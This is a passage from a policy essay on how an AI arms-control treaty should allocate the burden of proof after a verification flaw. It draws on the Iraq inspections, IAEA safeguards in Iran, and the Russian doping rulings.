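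These objections matter less if the agreement had several independent verification methods that the flaw did not affect. State B then has a fair chance of proving a real breach, and the presumption is reasonable. But an early agreement might rely on attestations and a few interviews, in which case the presumption comes close to an amnesty for past breaches.

### What the treaty would have to add

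The obvious repair is to keep the burden on State B while obliging State A to open its files. A clause might read:

> A party that alleges a breach during an affected period must prove it. After an invalidation, each party shall stop deleting the records listed in the annex, hand over by the agreed date any that it holds, and answer questions about them. A party that withholds a listed record on security grounds must justify doing so to the joint technical body. Failure to do any of these is itself a breach.

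In *Diallo*, the court asked whether a duty normally produces documents. The annex settles that question in advance by listing the records each party must keep. These could cover job schedules, chip purchases and repairs, electricity use, approvals for large runs and, where the parties can agree on it, training data. The annex should also set how long the records must be kept, since a flaw in the verification evidence can stay hidden for years.

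The security sentence is there because State A will almost certainly object that its training data is secret. In *Diallo*, Congo cited national security as a reason for denying Diallo a chance to contest his expulsion. The International Court of Justice answered that the state could not be the only judge of when that exception applied, and that Congo had given it no tangible information to support the claim. An AI treaty could have a neutral body examine sensitive records so that State B doesn't have to see them.

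The last sentence gives State B something it can prove. Letting State B also treat missing records as a sign of a forbidden run is a separate choice.

### Who makes the finding

A burden of proof requires someone to decide whether the accuser has met it. Arms control treaties often have no judge, and they usually separate the people who gather evidence from those who decide what it means.

Ifft calls the first job monitoring and the second verification, by which he means a political judgment about whether a party is complying. Inspectors may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This makes inspections less confrontational. It also reflects the fact that inspectors see one place at one time, while the judgment may need evidence from many sources. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter from a book on verification, similarly describes monitoring as good for spotting suspicious activity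 and the assessment that follows as far more subjective.

Treaties differ in who judges compliance. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that under the US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear treaties, each state decided for itself whether the other was complying. The two sides met in a joint commission to exchange explanations and work out technical fixes, but no independent body could rule on a dispute.

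Their account of the Krasnoyarsk radar shows how this works when the evidence is good. In the early 1980s, the United States detected a large radar under construction in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow one. It raised the matter in the commission in 1983. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and relied on an unusual definition of the country's "periphery". It eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance. The radar was a huge building that satellites could photograph throughout the dispute, whereas a finished training run leaves nothing comparable to inspect.

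Treaties with many members usually let a governing body decide whether a member has complied. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an executive council considers possible breaches, and the conference of all members refers the most serious to the United Nations. In 2003, the board of governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reported both North Korea's non-compliance and the agency's "inability to verify" that nuclear material had not gone to other uses. An AI treaty's technical body could use similar wording to report that it could not verify compliance during the 36 months, without accusing anyone of a breach.

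GCSP's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), a study by an international group of experts, found that responses to real and alleged breaches had been inconsistent and not always effective.

Who decides whether a breach occurred can matter more than the burden of proof the agreement sets. If each state judges for itself, State B can declare a breach on weak evidence, and the presumption only gives State A grounds to protest. If a joint commission must agree unanimously, State A can block any finding against itself, so it remains presumed compliant even when State B's evidence is strong. If the commission decides by majority vote, the result may depend on who else sits on it.

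## Presuming a violation unless the party disproves it

The opposite rule would treat State A as having broken the agreement during the 36 months unless it proves otherwise. State B would no longer need to find evidence inside another country's data centres, and State A could not benefit from having deleted its own records.

Two well-documented cases come close to this rule. Between 1991 and 2003 the UN Security Council made Iraq account for its banned weapons, and in 2016 the International Olympic Committee made Russian athletes show that they had been properly tested. Iraq failed, even though the weapons were probably gone. The athletes had a better chance because some had test results from outside the discredited system.

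### What Iraq had to declare

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* gave Iraq 15 days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Iraq also had to accept their destruction "under international supervision". The embargo on Iraqi exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had done all this. This condition put the burden of proof on Iraq, because the embargo continued for as long as the Council had doubts.

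Iraq broke the procedure almost immediately. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq kept back two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons, and later said it had secretly destroyed them in the summer of 1991. It also destroyed supporting documents. UNMOVIC, the second of two UN inspection bodies in Iraq, concluded in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that this made a full accounting impossible. Iraq hid its biological weapons programme until 1995, when the first inspection body, UNSCOM, had gathered too much evidence for Iraq to keep denying it.

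UNSCOM's inspections ended in December 1998. In November 2002 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)* offered Iraq "a final opportunity" and gave it 30 days to submit a full and accurate declaration of its weapons programmes. The resolution's first paragraph found Iraq already in breach, so false statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a "further" material breach.

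Iraq submitted some 12,000 pages, but they left many questions unanswered, UN News reported in *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003). The pages omitted a table showing an import of about 650 kilograms of growth medium, the nutrient that bacteria feed on. Iraq had admitted to this import in 1999. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Council that the omission looked deliberate because someone had renumbered the pages. That much medium could have produced about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax.

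### The missing anthrax

Iraq said it had made 8,445 litres of anthrax, all of it before 1991, and had destroyed the remaining bulk stock at its Al Hakam plant in July and August 1991. Inspectors compared this with what Iraq could have made. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) gives the estimates:

| Basis of the figure | Litres of anthrax |
|---|---|
| Iraq's declaration | 8,445 |
| UNSCOM's estimate from growth medium that Iraq could not account for | 15,000 to 25,000 |
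| UNSCOM's estimate from the equipment available | 22,000 to 39,000 |

UN News gave a capacity figure of about 24,000 litres in *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council*. These estimates showed only that Iraq could have made more than it declared, not that it had.

UNMOVIC had other reasons for suspicion. Iraq had planned to fit 12 aircraft tanks with sprayers, which would have needed over 24,000 litres, so it had little reason to stop production at the end of 1990. Two plants could have made about 7,000 litres in the first two weeks of January 1991. This matched separate information about the size of the undeclared stock, and it would have used about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, less than the 167 kilograms Iraq said it had lost to accident or theft. UNMOVIC also believed that Iraq had moved about 10,000 litres away from Al Hakam before the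 war. Iraq was unlikely to have brought it back just as inspectors were arriving, so the claimed destruction at Al Hakam probably never happened. UNMOVIC's "strong presumption" was that these 10,000 litres had survived and might still exist.

This wording is hard to reconcile with what Blix had told the Security Council less than six weeks earlier. Iraqi officials had asked for the benefit of the doubt. Blix replied, in an address the Independent printed as *The Blix Report* (2003), that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none, and that "presumptions do not solve the problem". But the Los Angeles Times had reported, in *Iraq Bears Burden of Proof*, that the inspectors would assume Iraq had such weapons unless it could prove otherwise.

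Blix's neutrality didn't help Iraq much, because the embargo would stay until the Council was satisfied. "We do not know" therefore had the same practical effect as "we think you have them". If an AI agreement suspends a state's rights until inspectors are satisfied, that state has the burden of proof even if the inspectors presume nothing.

Blix suggested that Iraq could produce budget papers, requests for funds, and the scientists and managers who had done the work. Iraq named about 400 people, while UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500. The inspectors asked 11 people for private interviews, and all insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on speaking at the Iraqi monitoring office.

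New documents could also weaken Iraq's case. It handed over an air force record showing that it had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but it had declared 19,500. Inspectors therefore had to treat 6,500 bombs, holding about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, as unaccounted for. An honest state that finds more of its old records will probably also find more contradictions.

### What had happened to it

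The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, a CIA-led team, then searched the country and questioned its scientists.

The Washington Times (2005) summarises the account of Rihab Taha, who had run Al Hakam. In April 1991 her staff moved anthrax to a bungalow near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces. Later that year they deactivated it with chemicals and dumped it nearby, on land surrounded by the barracks of the president's special guard. They never told the inspectors because they feared what the regime would do if it found out where they had dumped it.

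The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents* supports much of what UNMOVIC had suspected. Iraq had probably made thousands of litres more anthrax than it declared, had kept producing it until the day before the 1991 Gulf War began, and had moved and dumped some of the stock. UNMOVIC went wrong only in inferring that the anthrax might still exist. The group saw only a very small chance that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared anthrax until 2003. In a report by Fox News (2015), the inspector Rod Barton said, "We knew there was a lie, but we jumped to the wrong conclusions."

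So Iraq's claim that it had no anthrax left was probably true, but the account it gave in support was false. Inspectors might not have believed Iraq even if Taha had told the truth in early 2003. Samples from the dump could have shown that someone had poured anthrax there, but probably not how much. Inspectors had already had this problem at Al Hakam, where they found live anthrax at the declared disposal site but could not confirm the quantity or the date. In March 2003 Iraq promised to propose a way to measure what it had destroyed, according to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003), but UNMOVIC doubted that a study of the site would settle the question.

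Supervised destruction would have avoided this problem, because inspectors could have measured the anthrax before it went into the ground, which nobody could do afterwards. Even the Iraq Survey Group, with the country under occupation and the scientists free to talk, wrote in *Biological Warfare* that it lacked evidence "to document complete destruction".

Something similar could happen to State A. Its engineers might have kept to the training limit but used the chips for a secret military project that the agreement allowed, then lied about it. If State B caught the lie, it would naturally suspect a forbidden run. The few people who could explain the lie might also fear their own government more than they feared State B.

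In *The Commission has not...found evidence of the continuation or resumption of programmes*, Blix (2003) told the Council after the invasion that it was wrong to conclude that something exists "just because it is unaccounted for". He added that without the missing evidence, nobody could be confident that the old programmes had ended.

### Why a negative is hard to prove

State B can prove a forbidden run with one good piece of evidence, such as the model itself or a genuine log of the job, but no single record would let State A disprove one. UNMOVIC said that proving a negative is "in many cases" a "mission impossible" and warned that it leads to unending inspections.

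Clean test results are limited evidence of compliance. In September 1991, inspectors took samples from equipment at Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons production plant. A laboratory found no biological weapons agents in the samples, but Iraqi staff had cleaned the plant before the inspectors arrived. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) warns that negative samples "may easily lead to wrong conclusions".

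South Africa and Libya had an easier time satisfying inspectors because they could show a weapons programme that had existed and then stopped. Both admitted to their past programmes and invited inspectors in, and the inspectors accepted their declarations. If State A never trained a forbidden model, it has no programme to admit to and no dismantled equipment to show.

The problem is worse for computation than for weapons, for three reasons.

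First, making weapons usually leaves physical traces. In 1997, six years after Iraq said it had destroyed its stock of the nerve agent VX, inspectors found breakdown products of VX on the equipment that had made it. Foreign suppliers also had records of the chemicals they had sold to Iraq. By contrast, a chip that worked on a forbidden model in month 7 looks the same in month 36 as one that ran weather forecasts, and its purchase records show only that State A owned it.

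Second, State A would have to account for more than 97% of the chips' total computation to rule out a forbidden run, since such a run needs only about 2.6% of it. By comparison, Iraq declared about 35% of the 24,000 litres of anthrax it could have made.

Third, State A would have to show how heavily it used its chips. If they averaged 50% of their maximum speed rather than 40%, they did about another 9.5 × 10^26 operations, enough for nine forbidden runs. UNSCOM had similar trouble when it estimated Iraq's anthrax capacity from equipment. The top and bottom of its range were 17,000 litres apart, about twice the amount Iraq had declared. Accounting for the known work, however honestly, cannot rule out a violation smaller than the uncertainty about capacity.

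State A could re-run stored training data to show what some of the chips did, but only if it kept the data.

### Russian athletes and the Rio Olympics

On 18 July 2016, less than three weeks before the Rio Olympics, the investigator Richard McLaren reported that Russian officials had run a scheme to protect athletes from doping charges. The Moscow laboratory had falsified results on the orders of the deputy sports minister, and samples had been swapped at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. A negative Russian test therefore no longer showed that an athlete had not doped.

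Twelve days before the 2016 Rio Olympics, the International Olympic Committee (IOC, 2016) declined to ban the whole Russian team but decided that the presumption of innocence "cannot be applied" to Russian athletes. McLaren's report mentioned 20 summer sports, but the IOC extended the rule to all 28 because McLaren had only "skimmed the surface" of the data. Each athlete could still rebut the suspicion. Each sport's international federation had to examine every athlete's record individually, counting only reliable international tests, and could not rely on the absence of a positive test in Russia.

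The rowing federation, FISA, turned this into a rule that anyone could check. To compete, a Russian rower needed at least three anti-doping tests in the 18 months from 1 January 2015, analysed by laboratories accredited by the World Anti-Doping Agency other than the one in Moscow. Several samples taken on the same day counted as one test. FISA also said publicly that excluding a rower did not mean the rower had doped.

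The rule required evidence that already existed outside the athlete's control, so it was hard to fake and quick to check. However, athletes do not decide how often foreign testers visit. A clean rower with only two foreign tests would not meet the rule, and could do nothing about it in the time left. State A would be in the same position if State B demanded evidence of three inspections of every data centre during the affected period, when the agreement had provided for only one.

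The track and field federation applied a less precise test. An athlete had to have been under an adequate testing system outside Russia for long enough to give "substantial objective assurance of integrity", and only one qualified. A vague test like this leaves athletes guessing how much evidence is enough, though a precise rule can be unfair in borderline cases.

The UN had faced the same choice over Iraq. A 1999 resolution required its inspection body, UNMOVIC, to define clearly what Iraq had to do, which UNMOVIC understood as protection against "moving of the goalposts". Its 2003 document therefore ended the discussion of each issue with a list of steps Iraq could take. For anthrax, Iraq could hand over any remaining stock or prove its destruction, and explain why inspectors had found traces at a vaccine plant. UNMOVIC admitted that it could usually describe the problem precisely but often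 could not list every acceptable solution.

### The arbitrators' objection

The IOC had also barred any Russian who had ever received a doping sanction, even one already served. Two rowers, Anastasia Karabelshikova and Ivan Podshivalov, had served two-year bans several years earlier. They challenged both this rule and FISA's three-test requirement.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS OG 16/13* (2016), issued a day before the opening ceremony, described the IOC's general approach as a presumption of guilt "but one that is rebuttable", and supported it. The panel struck down the extra condition because an athlete with an old sanction had no way to rebut it. It left the three-test rule in place and told FISA to assess the two rowers under the IOC's general criteria without delay.

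State A must also be able to rebut a presumption against it in practice. It can't if the only evidence it could use is records that the agreement allowed it to delete.

The panel also had to decide whether the ban on past offenders was an eligibility rule or an additional sanction. Eligibility rules set out what an athlete needs to compete, such as a qualifying time. A rule that keeps athletes out because of something they did is a sanction. Earlier panels had held that a rule's effect matters more than its wording, and this panel concluded that the ban was an additional sanction.

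### Withholding a privilege or imposing a penalty

This difference mattered after the 2014 Sochi Games. In late 2017 the IOC disqualified dozens of Russian athletes from those Games and banned them from the Olympics for life. These were penalties for doping, so the IOC had to prove a violation by each athlete. On 1 February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport decided 39 of the appeals. It found too little evidence against 28 athletes and annulled their sanctions. It found violations by the other 11, but cut their lifetime bans to exclusion from the 2018 Winter Games. The arbitrators stressed that their task was to judge the evidence against each individual, not to decide whether the scheme had existed.

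The IOC still declined to invite some of the cleared athletes to the 2018 Games. Forty-five athletes and two coaches, some of whom the court had just cleared, asked the court to order their admission. It rejected their request on 9 February because the arbitrators regarded the invitation process as a decision about eligibility, not a sanction. The IOC could therefore decline to invite an athlete who had no proven violation.

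An AI agreement could divide the burden of proof in the same way. If State A wants something that depends on trust, such as approval for a larger training run or fewer inspections because of its good record, it is reasonable to expect State A to supply the evidence. State B should have to prove the violation if it wants a penalty, such as trade sanctions, a public finding of breach or the closure of State A's data centres.

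The line between the two is easy to abuse. An athlete who misses an Olympics may lose the main chance of a career, whatever the organisers call the exclusion. Formally, the Council would lift the embargo on Iraq once Iraq complied, but the embargo lasted more than 12 years. Similarly, if the agreement requires approval for every sizeable training run, refusing them all would halt much of State A's AI industry. The parties should judge a measure by its effect, as the arbitrators did, and treat a refusal on that scale as a penalty.

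### How often the presumption would be wrong

The best argument for reversing the burden is that State A has the evidence and decides how much of it to keep. Reversing the burden gives every state a reason to keep good records, at least if the rule is in the treaty from the beginning. A state that learns of the rule only after the flaw appears cannot recover records it has already deleted.

But many honest states would also fail to clear themselves. Suppose, as before, that 100 of 1,000 states broke the rule, that 60% of the honest states can prove their innocence, and that 10% of the cheats can fake such proof.

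- Of the 900 honest states, 540 clear themselves and 360 do not.
- Of the 100 cheats, 10 clear themselves and 90 do not.

The presumption would then produce 450 findings of violation, of which 360 (80%) would be wrong. For even half of the findings to be correct, 90% of honest states would have to disprove the presumed violation. This seems unlikely when the main record has just become worthless, unless the treaty had required states to keep good backup evidence.

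Supporters could answer that if a forbidden model could cause a catastrophe, wrongly accusing several honest states might be better than missing one cheat. This is a serious argument for inspecting more closely or holding back new approvals. It is a weaker argument for declaring a violation, because the declaration would not find the model or switch it off. A wrong finding can also do great harm. According to the Washington Times, the silence about the anthrax added to the suspicions that contributed to the decision to invade Iraq.

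The reversal in both precedents also followed strong evidence of wrongdoing. Iraq had hidden an entire weapons programme, and McLaren had found a fraud run by officials. A chip flaw alone is not strong evidence of wrongdoing. UNMOVIC cautioned that many lessons from Iraq might not apply elsewhere, because the Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated country.

The presumption also applied to only one side in the anthrax and FISA cases, since neither the inspectors nor FISA had to prove their own compliance. State A and State B used the same chips and lost the same records, so the presumption would apply to both. If neither could rebut it, both would be in violation on the day the flaw became public, and each could cite the other's breach as a reason to leave the agreement.

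Reversing the burden of proof is easier to defend in a narrower group of cases. Suppose State A had to keep certain job records for five years but destroyed them in the third, or quietly fixed the flaw in its own military systems before anyone else knew about it. State B would then have evidence of misconduct, and State A would have caused some of the uncertainty. It would be fair to require State A to explain those months, provided the treaty lists in advance what counts as an answer and allows enough time to produce it.

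## Treating the period as unverified until evidence is rebuilt

In the invented case, nobody can tell whether State A kept the rule, so neither presumption matches what the two states know. They could instead treat the 36 months as unverified and require each other to rebuild the evidence.

After an invalidation, this could work as follows:

1. The treaty's technical body declares the affected period unverified for every party that used the flawed component.
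2. Each party stops deleting records and declares what it still holds about the period.
3. The technical body checks those declarations against sources that the flaw could not have corrupted.
4. Where the new evidence is good enough, the body replaces the status with a finding, one site or one month at a time if necessary.

Until the evidence is rebuilt, State B cannot penalise State A for a breach, and State A cannot cite 36 months of compliance when it asks to do a larger training run. The duty to rebuild is essential because without it State A could wait indefinitely and lose little, which would be close to presuming compliance.

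### How nuclear safeguards handle it

Nuclear inspectors have had a version of this option for decades. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none of it has gone to weapons ("diversion"). Most safeguards agreements under the treaty follow a model text, INFCIRC/153.

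Paragraph 19 of that model lets the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states, report a state to the UN Security Council if the Board finds that inspectors are "not able to verify" that the state has diverted nothing to weapons. *Defining Noncompliance*, which Carlson wrote while heading Australia's safeguards office, suggests that the procedure in the IAEA's founding statute suits clear non-compliance, such as a detected diversion or a refusal to allow inspections, while paragraph 19 can also cover inconclusive investigations.

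Paragraph 18 lets the Board call on a state to take without delay any action that is "essential and urgent" for verification. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance.

The IAEA also has a milder way to report that it does not know. Its annual conclusions about states with safeguards vary in strength. For 61 states in 2024, it concluded only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. It could not draw any conclusion for three NPT members with no safeguards agreement in force. It has also stopped drawing conclusions about states that still use an outdated protocol for countries with little nuclear material, because that protocol limits what inspectors can do there. None of this accuses those states of anything. Few governments worry about a country with almost no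 uranium, and the IAEA applies the same rule to every state in the group.

### The dispute between Ford and Joyner

Lawyers disagree about how much the IAEA may ask a state to prove. In 2012 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists hosted a debate about Iran, whose safeguards agreement repeats paragraph 19 of the model agreement as Article 19. The IAEA had reported that it could verify Iran's declared material but could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material. It therefore could not conclude that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

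Daniel Joyner, a law professor, objected in Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* that only the first of these questions was the IAEA's business. The agreement requires the IAEA to apply safeguards "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", and those terms describe a process in which Iran makes a declaration and inspectors check it. On that reading, Iran was in full compliance, because the IAEA had confirmed that no declared material was missing. Joyner also checked the minutes of a 1995 meeting, which the IAEA had cited as evidence that its Board endorsed the wider reading. They recorded a statement by the chairman that the Board never voted on and that several members criticised.

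Christopher Ford, a former US non-proliferation official, took the opposite view in *IAEA Legal Standards* (Ford 2012). He pointed out that the agreement covers "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, so inspectors must be allowed to ask whether a state has left some out. The third participant, Andreas Persbo, agreed. He noted that the agreement allows special inspections beyond the routine ones, which would make little sense if the IAEA could look only at declared material.

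In the final round, Joyner objected that Ford's reading of the mandate would let the IAEA set any evidentiary standard it liked and make Iran "prove the negative", which no state would have agreed to. Ford answered that the agreement gives inspectors too little authority for the job. But he called the standard of proof for a report to the Security Council "fairly low", because the IAEA does not have to show that a diversion occurred, only that it is not clear enough that none did.

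Ford describes paragraph 19 accurately, but "standard of proof" is a slightly misleading name for it. The paragraph allows a finding about what the inspectors know, instead of making a diversion easier to prove. Inspectors can nearly always prove that they don't know something. Joyner's objection is strongest against the Board's power to send the state to the Security Council on that finding alone.

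Ford partly accepted this problem, writing that without better tools the IAEA might have to refer countries "more often than they deserve". Ford's remedy was the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Joyner instead wanted the IAEA to keep to the narrower question.

Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid much of this dispute by stating exactly what is unverified. In the invented case, the attestations covered State A's declared data centres, so the open question is whether those data centres were used for a forbidden run. If State A also had to show that it had no hidden data centres, the period might stay unverified forever, and State B could demand much more evidence than it lost through the flaw in the chips.

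### Iran since 2021

Evidence on Iran has been lost twice, once because of Iran's own decisions and once because of war followed by Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors. Neither loss involved a fault in the monitoring equipment.

The first loss involved the extra monitoring that Iran accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its commitments. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran stopped implementing the deal altogether on 23 February 2021 and removed all of the deal's surveillance and monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA then lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. This term means an unbroken record linking one verified count to the next, so that nothing could have been added or removed unnoticed.

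The second loss began in June 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found that Iran's poor cooperation over undeclared material amounted to non-compliance, and that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion. The same day, Iran told inspectors about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. They planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked that morning, and the United States later joined in. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

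The IAEA then tried to rebuild its evidence. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists what it wanted:

- a special report on the state of the bombed facilities and the enriched uranium in them;
- accounting reports on the nuclear material at the other facilities;
- updated design information for the facilities;
- access to check all of these.

This worked for a while at the undamaged sites. The two sides agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and by February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once except a power plant under construction, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. They got no access to the bombed facilities. Iran had declared the agreement over on 20 November 2025, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding regular reports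 on Iran's uranium.

In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without the declarations and access, it could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA Director General's report of 4 June, gives both letters and describes how the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, which stopped inspections a second time.

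Little has changed since. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in June and September 2026, but Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA replied that it was ready to resume work at short notice. It still did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

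### Which of Iran's gaps are permanent

The IAEA distinguishes between knowledge it can recover and knowledge it can't.

| What the IAEA lost track of | When | Can it recover the knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| How many centrifuges and key centrifuge parts Iran made, and how many it has | After monitoring ended in 2021 and Iran removed the equipment in 2022 | No, according to the IAEA |
| Iran's heavy water and uranium ore concentrate | The same period | No, according to the IAEA |
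| Enriched uranium at the bombed facilities | Since June 2025 | Possibly, from Iran's reports and new inspections |

The enriched uranium is the most dangerous item. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60% when the attacks began. Uranium at 60% is a short step from weapons grade, and this amount could be enough for ten bombs. Inspectors would normally check such material every month.

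Inspectors at least know what to look for in Iran. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) explains that the IAEA has records from just before the attacks, including a count of tagged storage cylinders by quantity and enrichment level. The uranium enriched to 60% would fit in 16 or more small cylinders. Inspectors could help Iran recover and sort what is left, then compare it with the old records. The work would be slow and dangerous because some of the uranium may be scattered in rubble alongside unexploded bombs. Rauf, who once headed verification policy at the IAEA, expects that doubts about Iran's figures might remain even after the comparison.

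The centrifuges are harder to account for because nobody watched Iran make them after early 2021. Inspectors could count every centrifuge they were shown, but they would have no production total to compare with the count, so it would not reveal a few hundred machines in a warehouse elsewhere.

State A's computing history is more like the centrifuge record than the uranium, because counting the chips cannot show what they were used for. Inspectors in Iran at least have a verified starting point, since Iran's earlier safeguards records are still good. In the invented case, State B has none, because the flaw was present from the first day.

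But State A did nothing to cause its loss, whereas Iran chose to take down the monitoring equipment in 2022, and it is natural to hold that choice against Iran.

### When silence counts against a state

Once State A has a duty to rebuild its evidence, State B will want to know what to infer if State A produces nothing. An adverse inference treats a party's failure to produce evidence as a sign that the evidence would have counted against that party. The inference is weaker the more often an honest state would also have nothing to produce.

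In the earlier calculation, the chance of a breach was 4.5% after a surviving layer gave a clean result. Suppose the treaty required each state to keep certain job records for five years, and that 90% of compliant states but only 20% of violators could produce satisfactory records on request.

Of 1,000 states, 45 are in breach and 955 are compliant. Among the violators, 80% (36 states) produce nothing, as do 10% of the compliant states (about 96). So 36 of the roughly 132 silent states broke the rule, or about 27%. A violator is eight times as likely to be silent as a compliant state, so silence multiplies the odds of a breach by eight.

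Now suppose the treaty never required anyone to keep these records. Most compliant states would have deleted them to save money or protect secrets. If 30% of compliant states and 10% of violators could produce the records, a violator is only about 1.3 times as likely as a compliant state to fail to produce them (90% against 70%). That failure would raise the chance of a breach from 4.5% to about 6%.

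| Situation | Compliant states that produce records | Violators that produce records | Silence multiplies the odds by | Chance of a breach if the state is silent | Chance of a breach if it produces records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty required the records | 90% | 20% | 8 | 27% | 1% |
| The treaty required them, but accidents destroyed half of all archives at random | 45% | 10% | 1.6 | 7% | 1% |
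| The treaty never required them | 30% | 10% | 1.3 | 6% | 1.5% |

All these percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. But the last column shows that good records are worth having even when nobody was required to keep them. State B can accept voluntary records from State A without treating their absence as suspicious.

State B should also be careful about counting several missing records as separate evidence. If State A can produce neither its job schedules nor its repair logs, multiplying the odds of a breach by eight twice would put the chance of one at about 75%. That would be right only if the two losses had unrelated causes. If both sets of records were in one deleted archive, State B learns little from the second loss that it had not already learned from the first.

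In nuclear safeguards, Carlson counts failure to produce records as a form of obstruction, which makes a breach more serious if it leaves the IAEA unable to rule out diversion. Under Carlson's approach, however, missing records alone would not put the onus on the state to show peaceful intentions. The IAEA would first have to find that the state had failed to declare material or an activity, or had removed material from safeguards, and that the failure was significant and its purpose not clearly peaceful.

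An outside event can weaken the inference further. If State B knows that a fire destroyed State A's archive, and has no reason to think State A started it, State B can learn almost nothing about compliance from the missing records, because an honest state would also be unable to produce them after such a fire.

Iran's silence is harder to interpret. Diversion would explain it, but so would fear of another attack, because an attacker could use a report on the enriched uranium's location to choose targets. In 2026, Iran complained to the IAEA that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and asked that inspection data not be "disclosed, misused or exploited".

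In February 2026 the IAEA proposed a less risky first step: examining the design of the Isfahan plant elsewhere, such as at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. Seven months later it had still been unable to review the design, according to the four governments' statement in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Refusing to show plans in an office counts more heavily against a state than refusing to open a tunnel that someone might bomb, although even the plans could help an attacker.

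State B could use the same approach. If State A says its training data is too secret to hand over, State B could first ask for something less sensitive, such as electricity bills or job schedules. If State A turns down an option that would have protected its secrets, State B can infer more from its silence.

An adverse inference is therefore justified only if the treaty required the record, State A controlled it, State B asked for it specifically and allowed enough time, and State A has no credible innocent explanation. Even then, the chance that a silent state broke the training limit is only 27% in the example. That may justify more inspections or a pause on new approvals, but not a finding that State A carried out a forbidden training run. State B can still hold State A responsible for breaking its duty to keep records.

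### The status may never end

An unverified status is supposed to be temporary, but nothing in it forces it to end. The IAEA's Board first found in June 2025 that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The Board's resolution of 10 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), repeated the finding and again called for information on Iran's nuclear material and facilities, and for access to check it. That November, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites.

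Evidence also becomes harder to rebuild over time. The IAEA warned in November 2025 that the longer it could not check Iran's declared material, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance about that material. In an AI case, the engineers who remember the jobs would change employers, and routine deletion would remove some of the remaining logs unless the parties stopped it at once.

If the period stays unverified until the record is complete, that status would be permanent for Iran's centrifuges and probably for parts of State A's 36 months. The parties therefore need to decide in advance how to treat the months whose evidence nobody can rebuild. They could mark those months as permanently unverified and rely on closer monitoring in future, without asking State A for evidence that no longer exists. The Board closed Iran's file on past weapons work in 2015 and new evidence later revived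 it, which suggests that the parties should also leave room to revise their decision.

Both states could also come to prefer the delay. If State A violated the agreement, it would prefer "unverified" to an investigation that might prove the violation. State B might like having a standing reason to refuse State A's requests. If both are content to wait, neither will press for the evidence, and only an outside deadline would force a decision.

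### An accusation in all but name

The finding may also hurt a state almost as much as a finding of breach would. Under paragraph 19, the Board can make the same report to the Security Council as it would for proven non-compliance, and can take some of the same measures. The state could therefore face sanctions even though the finding is worded neutrally.

The two findings have become hard to separate in Iran's case. The June 2026 resolution restates the non-compliance finding and, two paragraphs later, the "not able to verify" finding. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The formal ground was non-compliance, specifically Iran's failure to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). But the four governments that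 proposed the move also told the Board that the IAEA could not verify that no diversion had occurred.

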